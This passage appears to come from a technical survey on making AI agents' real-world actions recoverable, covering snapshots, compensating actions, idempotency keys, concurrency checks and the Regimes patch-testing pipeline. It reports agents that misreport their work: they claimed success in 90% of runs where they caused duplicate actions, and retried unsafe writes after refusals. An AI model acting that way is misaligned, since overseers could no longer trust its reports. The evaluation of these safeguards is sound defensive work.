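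The three users share the analysis but no code for acting on it, because DeFiPy deliberately has no function that signs or sends a transaction. Someone who wants to trade has to write that part separately, including the handling of secret keys and transaction fees. The notebook, the backtest and the agent's analysis don't test that part, so a strategy can do well in all three and the real transaction can still have the wrong currency or too low a fee.

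### What restoring a copy does not undo

A machine can save its own files and memory and restore them later. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, uses this to treat each command from a coding agent as a transaction, which should take effect completely or not at all. The sandbox runs harmless commands directly and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the agent's workspace, and it restores the copy if the command reports an error.

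The sandbox restored the workspace in all 20 trials with failing commands, but it detects a failure only when the command reports an error. If a command deletes the wrong file without an error, the sandbox treats it as a success and discards the copy that still had the file.

Installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds in the sandbox and 4.69 seconds without it. Most of the difference came from copying the whole 250 MB workspace. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the sandboxed time is 39% longer. A copy-on-write snapshot like Planarian's would avoid most of the copying.

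A faster snapshot would not help with effects outside the machine. If an agent emails a customer and then fails, restoring the files doesn't recall the email. If it rents a computer from a cloud provider, that computer keeps running and costing money after the restore. The restored files may not contain the computer's identifier, and then the agent has no record of a computer to switch off. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Safe to Resume?*, in which an agent requests an access key, loses its record of the key and requests another, while the first remains valid.

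Forks have the same limit. TimeTravelContainer copies the connections between programs inside the container, but not the servers outside. If code in six branches sends the same email, the customer gets six copies. An emit-only function avoids this because the host of a fork can collect the proposed emails without sending them.

Restoring an agent can even cause a new external effect. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that used reference numbers to recognize repeated requests. They then restored the agent to a point just before the transfer. The restored agent had no record of the transfer, so it sent the money again with a new reference number, and the bank treated this as a separate transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

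Restoring an agent from saved progress can fail whether the save comes before or after an external action. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 tasks, interrupting each task between the action and the save. When the action came first, 90 of the restored runs went wrong, typically by repeating it. When the save came first, 93 went wrong because the saved progress listed an action that had never happened.

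### Compensating actions

A compensating action counteracts an earlier one, like the reversing methods in Cloudflare's rollback. For a flight booking, it would be a cancellation, and for the rented computer, a request to the cloud provider to shut it down. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a system that keeps a log of an agent's tool calls and uses it as follows:

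1. If a call fails, the system tries it again when the error looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it looks for another tool that can do the job.
3. If there is none, it goes back through the completed calls, latest first, and runs the compensating action for each.

The order matters because later actions may depend on earlier ones. The system also needs the right inputs, such as the confirmation number from the booking. It gets the pairs of actions and compensating actions from the tools' descriptions or the developer, and otherwise uses a model to find them. If it can't find a compensating action, it treats the original call as having no side effects, which is reasonable for a weather query but wrong for an email. Perera and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

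Planarian is stricter and refuses any outside request that it can't compensate for. Its prototype supports only database changes written in SQL. Before a change, it stores the old values of the affected rows, and afterward it notes which rows the change touched. It can then restore the old values and delete any rows the agent added. This assumes that nobody else is working on the same data. If a colleague edits one of those rows in the meantime, restoring the old value could erase that edit.

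Compensation also isn't enough for a fork, because the original and the fork would both write to the one real database and see each other's changes. Planarian therefore lets a fork use a database only if the database itself supports branches, as Neon and Dolt do.

### Where compensation fails

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip. The agent can cancel the flight for a full refund, but canceling the hotel costs a fee, and the confirmation email can't be undone. The system makes the reservations at once, because the agent needs the providers' answers, and holds the email until everything else has succeeded. If the flight falls through, the system cancels the reservations and discards the email.

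In a test of this rule, the system stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should. The result depends on developers applying the right labels, because the system immediately sends any email labeled as reversible.

As with the recorder sketched for Cloudflare, the agent can't continue if its next step needs the result of an action the system is holding back. If the system instead makes reservations early, they are visible to others, so a hotel could turn away another guest before the agent cancels.

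*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives a customer's forfeited deposit as an example of a loss that no later action by the agent can reverse.

A compensating action can itself fail. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, stress that such an action is a separate operation with its own permissions and errors. If a request to cancel a hotel booking times out, the agent doesn't know whether the room is still booked. A compensating action may also leave the original effect in place, since deleting the record of a message doesn't withdraw the message.

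Sometimes the host doesn't know whether there is anything to compensate. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this by letting a service carry out a change and then dropping its confirmation. Agents that simply retried duplicated the change in 53.3% of trials. A local log of the agent's actions lowered this only to 51.7%, because it recorded the agent's request but not whether the service had acted on it.

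Idempotency keys let a service recognize a repeated request. Only three of the 12 services supported them, and the keys prevented every duplicate there, but duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of trials across all 12. The agents used two small models, and stronger ones might do better, for instance by first checking whether the change had gone through. The keys also work only if the agent sends the same key again, as the bank transfers above show.

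Mohammadi and colleagues also compared recovery methods on simulated customer service tasks in which they made 30% of tool calls fail. Their system finished 57% of the tasks without leaving stray changes behind, while restoring a saved point and replaying from it finished 53%, and compensation on its own finished at most 7%. With only 30 tasks per method, the gap between 57% and 53% is too small to show that holding effects back improves recovery from ordinary errors. Holding effects back has a clearer advantage for emails and other actions that nobody can reverse.

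### When the same code acts differently the second time

Code that succeeds on a fork may behave differently when run again. Wu and colleagues tested for such differences using E2B, a sandbox service that saves both files and memory. They restored each of 347 agent tasks to a random saved point and reran the rest of the task three times under the same outside conditions. In 175 tasks, at least one new run differed in a way that could affect the outcome.

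A model chose the steps in these tasks, and the differences were larger when the saved state left open what to do next or what counted as success. A finished function that makes no model calls has fewer reasons to vary, but some remain:

- **Time.** "Refund every order that is late now" selects different orders an hour later. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in saved states whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, and the most common was the word "now". They recommend saving the actual time instead.
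- **Randomness.** A fork of a program's memory usually includes the state of its random number generator. Two forks may then draw the same "random" numbers, and a later run from a fresh start may draw others.
- **Environment.** A library version, a setting or the speed of the machine can differ between the fork and the live system. Taking snapshots can itself change the timing. When Planarian saved a game after every step but gave the agent no way to go back, the agent scored higher than without snapshots. Guo, Chen and colleagues had included this comparison because snapshots can shift the timing of the game's frames.

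Shopify Functions avoid the first two problems by having no clock or random numbers. For other code, the host can supply the time with the event, as ActiveGraph does. It can also supply a fixed random seed, and then reuse both values in the live run.

With an emit-only function, the host may not need a second run. If an engineer approves the list of refunds that a function proposed on a fork, the host can apply that list to the live shop after checking that the orders haven't changed. Running the function again could produce a list that nobody has reviewed.

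## Applying proposed actions after the state has changed

A function proposes an action based on the state it read, but on a live system that state can change before the host applies the action. Suppose an account holds 100 dollars. A function reads the balance and proposes a payment of 80, but another agent spends 50 before the host makes the payment. The payment would now overdraw the account by 30 dollars. The risk grows if the function runs on a fork and an engineer takes an hour to approve its proposal.

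### Four ways to deal with a change

The host can recheck the condition when it applies the action. In a database, a single statement can check the balance and make the payment:

```
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 80
WHERE id = 7 AND balance >= 80;
```

With 50 dollars left, no account meets the condition, so the database changes nothing. If the other agent had spent only 10 dollars, the payment would go through. The check and the write have to be one step, because if the host checks first and writes afterward, the balance can change again in between.

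The host can also compare version numbers. The database raises a record's version number each time the record changes. The host notes the number when it builds the view, say 17, and makes the payment only if the number is still 17. This check doesn't require anyone to work out which facts the payment depends on, but it also blocks the payment after a harmless change, such as a corrected phone number.

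Rechecking can miss a change that a version number catches. Suppose the function always proposes paying out 80% of the balance. It proposes 80 dollars when the balance is 100, and then someone deposits another 100. The recheck still allows the payment of 80 dollars, although the function would now propose 160.

A third option is to reserve the money in advance. If the host sets aside 80 dollars before the other agent spends anything, that agent can spend only the remaining 20. This protects the payment, but the other agent can't use the reserved money even if the first agent never spends it.

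Finally, the host can run the function again on a new view. This takes little time if the function is short and makes no model calls. However, anyone who approved the first proposal has to review the new one.

Rerunning takes far more computation when a model makes each decision. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten tasks in which several agents changed the same data. Rerunning an agent's work after a conflict used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in sequence, and was slightly slower. Locking the data in advance was only 4% faster than running the agents in sequence, partly because agents often waited for each other.

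### How well the checks work

Zheng and colleagues, who also described the lagging database copies in the refund example, compared these checks on 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. In scripted trials, they changed the data at the worst possible moment.

| Check | Unsafe writes, of all trials | Writes blocked after a harmless change | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
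| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, write afterward | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Counter that rises with any change to the system | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version number of the record | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition rechecked as part of the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

Checking the state before writing did no better than not checking, because every change happened between the check and the write. When other programs wrote at random times instead, at most 0.2% of attempts that checked first resulted in unsafe writes.

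Rechecking finds only the problems that someone has written a condition for. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the recheck missed all five. In one, another program began to use a file just before the host deleted it. The record of that use was in a different table, so the file still looked safe to delete based on its own record. Adding a condition about the other table helped only if the new record was already there when the deletion began. To prevent the problem completely, both programs had to lock the file's record first.

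The host should keep track of which version of the record the model saw, rather than rely on the model to report it. When models had to report the version number, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong one in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check let an unsafe write through. Across three models, this made 4.9% of decisions unsafe, compared with none when the host supplied the number.

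If a model decides what to do after a refusal, the explanation it receives also affects its choice. When models learned only that the version had changed and got possibly outdated data, they retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. When they learned which condition had failed and saw the current value, this fell to 1.6%.

### The Effect Commit Contract

Even if the state hasn't changed, applying an action can do more than the proposal describes. Many databases have triggers, pieces of code that run automatically when a record changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The database makes the change and reports success, but a trigger also creates a notification that nobody approved.

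Their system, EffectMatch, checks the result of an action before saving it. They call its rules the Effect Commit Contract, and for the invoice they work as follows:

1. The application lists the changes it approves. Here, the invoice's status goes from pending to paid and nothing else changes.
2. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If the vendor lands on a blocklist in the meantime, the approval becomes invalid. A retry can't use it a second time.
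3. The agent's tool calls change a private copy of the data. In a database, this can be an open transaction, whose changes stay invisible to others until the database commits them.
4. EffectMatch finds all the changes in the copy and compares them with the approved list.
5. If they match, it saves the copy. If not, it discards the copy, including the changes that were fine.
6. It records the decision, and later steps in the workflow may start only if the record shows a match.

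In the invoice example, EffectMatch finds two changes where the application approved one, so it discards both.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by introducing errors, such as missing writes, duplicate writes and altered amounts. The table shows how many wrong results each method saved. The ordinary safeguard in the first row was a set of rules about which tables a command may change. In the other two rows, the safeguard discarded the private copy if a tool reported an error.

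| Tasks | Wrong results produced | Saved with no check | Saved with the ordinary safeguard | Saved with EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 27 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 shopping, support and travel tasks | 117 | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 tasks of the same kinds | 492 | 492 | 276 | 0 |

EffectMatch saved every correct result in the runs without errors. In the largest test, the ordinary safeguard lost 21 of 618 correct results because the agent had recovered from a tool error in those runs.

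These tests gave EffectMatch the right answer to compare with. For the first 15 tasks, the researchers calculated the approved result with hand-written rules, and for the 206 they used the saved result of an earlier correct run. The tests therefore show that the comparison works, but they don't measure how often an application would list the right changes in practice. In the refund example, the application would have to calculate the 40 dollars from its own records. If it copied the amount from the function's proposal, the 40-cent refund would match the approval.

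The researchers also ran three live agent setups on six of the tasks. All 54 runs with EffectMatch produced correct results, so it had no real mistakes to catch. It initially failed to save three of them because the agent ended without triggering the final check. The researchers fixed this and repeated those runs successfully.

EffectMatch typically added about 1 millisecond to each of 18 business tasks. This made them about four times slower because they originally took less than a millisecond. In PostgreSQL, checking for ways to write outside the monitored tables raised the time for one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. EffectMatch also locks those tables while it works, so other programs have to wait to write to them.

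Many outside services don't allow a change to be inspected before it takes effect. In a test with GitHub, the system could read the result only after making the change. It detected all 40 wrong titles and stopped the next step each time, but the wrong titles stayed on the site.

### Idempotency keys

Even if a payment is correct, the host could pay the customer twice if an outside service's response gets lost and the host sends the request again. Idempotency keys prevent this if the service accepts them. The host creates a unique key for the payment, saves it and sends it with the request. The service stores the key with its response, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored response instead of making a second payment.

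Stripe's *Idempotent requests* adds a safeguard against misuse. If a request has an old key but a new amount, Stripe returns an error.

The host should create the key when it accepts a proposal, because every retry has to use the same key. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a trusted program records an identifier, a payee and a spending limit before it requests each payment, and retries use the identifier as their key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. This needs no stored record, but a retry in the next block would get a new key. Two identical payments within one block would get the same key, even if the agent meant to make both.

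Stripe may also delete a key after 24 hours, and reusing a deleted key would make a new payment. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and look up what happened. It gives similar advice for error 500, a general server failure, because the payment may have gone through despite the error and retrying with the same key only returns the stored error. These rules apply to the first version of Stripe's interface. In the second, the window is 30 days and a retry tries to finish the failed work.

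If the first request is still running, Stripe answers a repeat with a conflict error, which a client could mistake for a failed payment.

Test and live services may treat idempotency keys differently. According to *Idempotency*, an August 2024 documentation page from the payment company Checkout.com, keys lasted 24 hours in production but 120 seconds in the test environment. A host that retried a payment after three minutes would have paid twice in testing and once in production.

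### A budget that several agents share

The checks described so far work best when the condition concerns a single record. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give an example of a condition that involves more than one. A team is allowed to spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both see 1 credit left in the budget and make the transfer, so the team has spent 11. Checking the accounts' version numbers wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither agent changed the other's account.

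Splitting the budget in advance would prevent this. But as *Global Coherence* (2026) points out, one agent then can't use what another leaves over. Sterling's host also prevents it by handling one proposal at a time, but this makes every team wait for every other team.

MasuGate, the system Peng and Wu describe, makes actions wait for each other only if they depend on the same data. Its rule for the team budget looks like this, in simplified form:

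```
deny transfer when
  spent(team, 24h) + amount > limit(team)
```

The functions `spent` and `limit` belong to trusted code that manages the budget data. They give the rule a read-only view of the current figures, so it doesn't have to rely on numbers the agent supplies. The trusted code also declares that both functions, and the transfer itself, depend on this team's budget. When an agent requests a transfer, MasuGate does the following:

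1. It locks the team's budget. Transfers by other teams can continue.
2. It evaluates the rule using the current figures.
3. If the rule allows the transfer, MasuGate makes it and updates the amount spent.
4. It records the decision and releases the lock.

The second agent's request waits for the first to finish. By then the team has spent 10 credits, so the rule blocks the transfer. Peng and Wu prove that the outcome always matches one in which the actions ran one at a time and the rules allowed each of them. The proof assumes that the trusted code declares every dependency and that all changes to the data go through MasuGate.

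In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50, and MasuGate let through exactly 50. A program that checked the budget and then made the transfer let through 79.4 on average. Cedar, a widely used policy engine, let through 80.8 when the request included the amount spent.

Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases with limits on daily cost, team budgets and stock. The comparison used two existing agent-control systems, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. The figures are averages of five runs.

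| System | Purchases made | Purchases that were still valid | Share no longer valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 18% |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 38% |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0% |

Both existing systems checked team budgets and stock before a delay that simulated the agent's thinking or a person's review, and the database changed only after the delay. Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit because it checked each cost and charged it against the limit at the same moment. The purchases followed a script with no language model, and half of them used the same team and item, so real error rates could be much lower.

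MasuGate was about as fast as the same rule written by hand into the database code, handling 88.9 transfers a second against 88.8. A single lock for all teams was slightly faster than MasuGate when transfers were very short. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, the single lock handled 52.7 a second, compared with 86.4 for MasuGate.

Approvals are harder because a person may take hours to decide, and the budget may be gone by then. MasuGate can recheck the rule after the approval, but in Peng and Wu's test another agent had always used up the budget first. It can also make competing transfers wait, or reserve the amount and refuse competing transfers that no longer fit. Both methods kept every approval valid. With 64 teams, however, only 7.5% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second approval period when competing transfers had to wait, and only 12.4% with reservations,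 compared with 18.0% with rechecking.

### When an outside service gives no clear answer

MasuGate can protect data that its trusted code can lock, but Peng and Wu leave outside services to future work. Some services let the host attach a precondition to a request, such as "only if the version is still 17". Without a precondition, the host can only check the state and then send the request, and the state may change in between. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar gap by asking a separate service for permission just before writing to the database. When they forced changes into the gap, 9.1% of all trials ended in an unsafe write. When changes came at random moments, the rate was at most 0.5%.

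The host may also be unable to find out whether a request succeeded. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services, with instructions to carry out every action exactly once. When the service had acted but its response was lost, the six strongest models looked up what had happened before trying again, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the service acted 90 seconds after the agent sent its request, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases, because the lookup found nothing yet. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, as the agent saw no error and had no reason to look.

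Li proves that a host can't solve the problem of late requests by looking up the result unless it knows the longest possible delay. Every lookup gives the same answer whether the request was lost or is still on its way. The host has to resend a lost request to finish the job, so it will also resend one that is still on its way.

Waiting before the lookup helps if delays are short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to the right result in 99% of runs. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84%.

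Idempotency keys worked better. When Li let every service accept them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% in tests with four of the models. None of the 432 retries that sent a late request again with its original key caused a duplicate. The remaining problems came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. If a service accepts no keys, the host may have to leave the action unresolved and ask a person. The host also can't rely on the agent to notice a duplicate, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had caused one.

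While the outcome of a payment is unknown, the host has to decide whether to count it against the budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the money reserved until there is proof that the payment failed, and writes it off if the outcome stays unknown. The host could therefore write off 80 dollars that never left the account. *Pollard* (2026) lets reservations expire, so that a crashed agent doesn't block the budget forever. Another agent can then spend the 80 dollars, and if the first payment goes through late, the total may exceed the budget.

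## How Regimes tests model-written patches before they go live

The checks described so far evaluate one proposed action at a time, so a faulty function can keep proposing bad actions until somebody repairs it. If a model writes the repair, the repair needs testing too. Nakajima's Regimes (June 2026) automates both the repair and the testing for an agent built on ActiveGraph. A model writes a patch for one part of the agent, and the patch has to pass four tests before Regimes installs it. The patch is also a proposed action, but it changes the agent instead of an order or a balance.

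### From a wrong answer to a patch

The agent answers questions about long chat histories. Nakajima took the questions from LongMemEval-S, a 500-question benchmark. For each question, the agent ranks the old messages by relevance and selects as many as fit into a prompt. A model called the reader then answers from those messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reader and also wrote the patches.

When an answer is wrong, Regimes works out where the agent lost the information it needed:

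- The ranking didn't find the right message.
- The ranking placed the message high enough, but the prompt had no room for it.
- The ranking placed the message high enough, but the agent didn't select it.
- The reader had the message and still answered wrongly.

Regimes counts these failures and asks the model for a patch for the most common repairable type. If the prompt ran out of room, the patch changes the ranking. If the reader had the message but still failed, the patch edits the reader's instructions. In his talk on ActiveGraph, Nakajima presents this as a safeguard, because the model may edit only the part identified in the diagnosis.

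Regimes diagnoses failures using the benchmark's list of the messages that contain each answer. A live agent has no such list, so Regimes can diagnose failures only on questions that somebody has already annotated. After "going live", the patched agent answered only benchmark questions, rather than serving customers as it would in a shop.

### The four tests

1. **Static check.** Regimes examines the patch's code without running it and refuses malformed code.
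2. **Sandbox run.** Regimes runs the patch in isolation, where a crash can't stop the main program.
3. **Evaluation on 50 questions.** These include the failures that prompted the patch. The patch has to reduce the type of failure it targets without lowering overall accuracy.
4. **Confirmation on 100 other questions.** Regimes measures accuracy with the patch, removes it, and measures again. Earlier patches stay in place for both measurements.

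Regimes also tests patches on a confirmation set because a patch can fit the first 50 questions too closely. In an early run, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on the first set but by only 4 on the confirmation set.

By default, a patch passes the confirmation if accuracy doesn't fall. In the talk, Nakajima describes a stricter rule, under which Regimes accepts only improvements. The difference matters for one of the runs below.

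Regimes writes each verdict to the append-only log around which Nakajima built ActiveGraph, so the log covers rejected patches as well as promoted ones.

### What each test rejected

Nakajima ran Regimes five times, each time with a new random selection of 50 and 100 questions. The model wrote 44 patches in total. Nakajima reports the figures for ranking changes separately, and subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for prompt edits.

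| | Changes to the ranking | Edits to the reader's prompt | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Refused by the static check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected on the 50 questions | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Rejected on the 100 questions | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Promoted | 1 | 13 | 14 |

The table has no row for the sandbox run because the other stages account for all 44 patches. Either no patch crashed in the sandbox, or Nakajima counted crashes under another stage. He lists sandbox crashes among the problems a real model causes, but these five runs don't show how well the sandbox would contain a harmful patch.

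Nearly all rejected patches failed on the first 50 questions. Every prompt edit that reached the 100-question confirmation passed, so for prompt edits that step only measured the gain. A stricter threshold might have blocked some of them.

### The successful patches were mostly advice

The patches that helped most add text to the reader's prompt, although Regimes stores each one as a Python file. One promoted patch consists of seven rules that tell the reader to trust the messages it receives instead of answering "I cannot find", to work out phrases like "last week" from the date of the conversation, and to count across all conversations when a question asks for a total. The model wrote similar rules in separate runs that shared no information.

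A change to the ranking is closer to an ordinary program, since it has to calculate a useful score for many different messages. Only one of the 13 passed, and some of the others lowered accuracy by up to 46 percentage points on questions that span several conversations. Nakajima suggests that the ranking was rarely the main problem in these runs, and that ranking code may be harder to write than a paragraph of advice. His data can't separate these two explanations. Regimes is therefore good evidence about testing prompt edits, but much weaker evidence about testing code like the refund function.

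The reader may also follow written advice where it doesn't apply, a weakness that code can avoid. In one run, a patch broke two previously correct answers. One question asked how many times the user had worn a new pair of black Converse shoes, and the correct answer was six. The benchmark files this question under "knowledge-update", and the patch told the reader to use the most recent value for all questions of that type, but this one required counting. The other question asked which bike the user had serviced the past weekend, and a rule about working out people's ages from dates pushed the reader toward an unnecessary calculation.

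Nakajima suggests turning such rules into small functions that first check whether they apply. For example, a function could pick the newest value only after finding the same fact with different values on different dates. He hasn't tested any of these functions, and he expects them to be hard to write because the reader now works out what a message means.

### How much accuracy improved

Each run has a seed, the number that determines its random selection of questions. The table shows the results on the 100 confirmation questions, so each percentage point is one question.

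| Seed | Before | After | Change | Answers fixed | Answers broken | p-value | Patches promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 88% | +10 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 7 | 74% | 82% | +8 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 1 |
| 11 | 77% | 83% | +6 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 2 |
| 23 | 71% | 76% | +5 | 7 | 2 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 101 | 78% | 79% | +1 | 7 | 6 | 1.000 | 6 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the patches were equally likely to fix an answer and to break one. Two runs have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only seed 5 does after a correction for running five tests. Even seed 5's p-value is too favorable, because Regimes used the same 100 questions to approve four patches in a row. Nakajima proposes checking the final agent on a third set of questions not used to choose the patches.

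The five runs aren't independent either, because they all drew from the same 500 questions. Two random selections of 100 would share about 20 on average. Nakajima therefore treats the combined count of 43 answers fixed and 13 broken as a description, not as a significance test.

The smaller gains are close to the noise. The reader can answer the same question differently on another day, and Nakajima estimates that this can move accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points.

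A model, GPT-4o, also graded the answers, which could have inflated the gains. Every promoted prompt edit begins with an instruction to the reader not to hedge. If GPT-4o gives confident answers higher grades, some of the "fixed" answers may only sound better. In the run with seed 7, the reader still correctly handled all six questions whose answers weren't in the chat history. This is weak evidence against invented answers, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o favors confident ones.

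The gains don't seem to depend on the reader writing its own advice. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the patches for the same reader, the gains for seeds 5, 7 and 23 were each one point higher than in the table. Its patches for the other two seeds all failed.

Nakajima didn't test whether the diagnosis helps. A model that received the same wrong answers without any diagnosis might write equally good patches.

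### A run that approved too many patches

In the run with seed 101, the agent started with only six wrong answers among the first 50 questions, so there was little to repair. Regimes still promoted six patches, five of them prompt edits. The confirmation results for those five were +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points. The fourth prompt edit fixed five answers and broke five others, but it passed the lenient threshold because accuracy hadn't fallen. The agent ended the run one point above where it had started.

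These step-by-step figures are hard to interpret. Nakajima says that each one compares the agent with and without the newest patch, while the earlier patches stay in place. But for seed 5, the figures for the last of the four patches (11 answers fixed and one broken) are identical to those for the whole run, and the last patch for seed 101 matches its whole run too. If the stated method is right, the earlier patches had left accuracy about where it began, although all but one of them had passed with a gain. Nakajima attributes this to later patches reworking the same questions as earlier ones. The numbers would also fit a comparison with the original, unpatched agent. The totals for each run are the same either way.

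To fix this, he proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping once new patches no longer bring gains larger than the noise. He predicts that this would have stopped the run with seed 101 after the +9, but he hasn't tried it.

Nakajima describes another project, an entry for a Pokémon card game competition, in which the rule for accepting changes takes chance into account. When he asked for a couple of extra energy cards in the deck, the coding agent treated the request as a proposal to test. It suggested playing 200 simulated games against three reference players and accepting the change only if the win rate rose and met a statistical criterion. He estimates that 20 to 30 of about 80 proposed changes passed.

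### Four faults that a passing test suite missed

Regimes could originally change only the ranking. Nakajima then added prompt edits, and the new version passed all its tests. Those tests used a mock author, which returned prepared patches instead of calling a model.

With a real model, Regimes never got a prompt edit to work. It kept writing changes to the ranking and then stopped. Nakajima found four separate faults, and finding each one took another costly run:

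1. **An outdated label.** Regimes still listed the failures that prompt edits could repair as beyond repair, so it never asked for a prompt edit. Nakajima removed the separate label. Regimes now works out which failures it can repair from the same table that matches failures to parts of the agent.
2. **Stopping too early.** When Regimes ran out of attempts on the most common type of failure, it ended the whole run. It now moves on to the next type and stops only when none is left.
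3. **A patch in the wrong place.** Regimes installed prompt edits in a pipeline that the evaluation never read. The reader answered with its old instructions, the score didn't change, and Regimes discarded every prompt edit.
4. **A crash after bad code.** When the static check refused a malformed patch, Regimes neither tried again nor moved on. The run ended without recording a reason.

The faults hid one another. While the outdated label kept Regimes from requesting prompt edits, nobody could notice that the evaluation ignored those edits.

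### Good code that fails a broken test

The refund function that paid 40 cents was bad code that passed because the test and live data used different units. The misplaced patches in Regimes show the opposite error, since they were useful but failed because the test didn't contain them. Both errors come from a difference between the test setting and the one where the code is supposed to work.

Wrong rejections are harder to notice. A customer who gets 40 cents back will probably complain, and then an engineer looks at the code. But nobody runs a discarded patch, so nobody sees its benefits. In this case, Nakajima could easily have concluded that prompt edits don't help, yet prompt edits later made up 13 of the 14 patches that Regimes promoted in the five runs.

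The log doesn't protect against this mistake and can spread it. Nakajima values the record of rejected patches because later attempts can look up what has already failed. With the third fault in place, the log would have recorded the scores accurately but listed working patches as failures, steering later attempts away from them.

An engineer can catch this fault by testing a patch with an obvious effect. In an invented example, a patch tells the reader to answer "banana" to every question, which should drop accuracy to about zero. If accuracy stays at 74%, the evaluation isn't using the patch, and a score of "no change" for any other patch is not evidence that the patch has no effect.

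### A stand-in that writes bad code

The mock author had produced only clean patches. Nakajima replaced it with one that imitates a real model's mistakes. It returns valid patches that don't help, valid patches that make the answers worse, code with syntax errors, and code that crashes in the sandbox.

He also changed Regimes so that every failed patch goes through the same piece of code, which adds one to the attempt count for that type of failure. A separate safeguard prevents a run from ending without a recorded reason. The most important new test repeats the sequence that had broken a real run: two rejected patches, followed by one that the static check refuses. Regimes passes if it then moves on to the next type of failure.

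Nakajima concludes that test data should come from real runs, and that a mock should be at least as messy as what it replaces. He also says the messier mock would have caught all four faults at once. That is easy to believe of the fourth fault, which a single malformed patch would have exposed. The third did not involve messy code. A harmful patch could have exposed it, but only in a test that used the real evaluation and expected the score to drop. If the mock had supplied the scores as well as the patches, the test would have passed despite the fault.

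### A second task exposes hidden assumptions

Nakajima originally wrote Regimes as a script for LongMemEval. To use it for other tasks, he separated the general part from the task-specific part. Each task now has to supply a way to score answers, the points where a patch may change the agent, the categories of failure, and a summary of the outcome. The tests and the decisions to promote or discard a patch use only these four.

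He checked the new version by running it and the old one on the same inputs with the same seed. The two logs had to match byte for byte, including each diagnosis, verdict and promotion. This is a strict test of whether the rewrite changed anything, but it can't find an assumption that both versions share. While LongMemEval was the only task, the general part could assume something that was true of LongMemEval but not of other tasks, and the test would still pass. Testing a client against an emulator similarly misses any error that the two share.

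The second task was to turn questions into SQL, a database query language. Regimes scores an answer by running the query and comparing the rows it returns with the correct ones. The failures also differ from those in the first task, and include joining the wrong tables and forgetting to group the results.

Building this task exposed four places where the general part still assumed it was working on LongMemEval. The most serious affected the decision to promote a patch. To check whether the targeted failure had become less common, Regimes counted failures using LongMemEval's categories. It would have looked for messages that didn't fit into the prompt, when the actual problem was a faulty join. This would have broken the decision for every later task, however good the patch was.

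After Nakajima moved these assumptions into the LongMemEval part, eight-line calls to the shared code replaced the SQL task's own code for comparing results and running the sandbox. He takes this as evidence that the general part was no longer tied to one task, since the SQL task would otherwise have kept its own code.

The SQL task shows that Regimes can run its tests on a different kind of agent, but not that it can improve one. The model already answered nearly all the SQL questions correctly, which left almost nothing to repair.

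## Rehearsing a plan with tools that do nothing in the LLMbda calculus

Regimes can test a patch many times because a wrong answer to a benchmark question does no harm. Testing a plan that pays bills is harder, since every trial on the live account would send money. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a banking agent that first practices on an invented account, where the payment tool does nothing. The agent is called Randori, after the free sparring in Japanese martial arts.

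The main purpose of the rehearsal is to keep text written by strangers away from the model while it corrects its plan. It also prevents unintended payments.

### Why a failed plan is hard to repair

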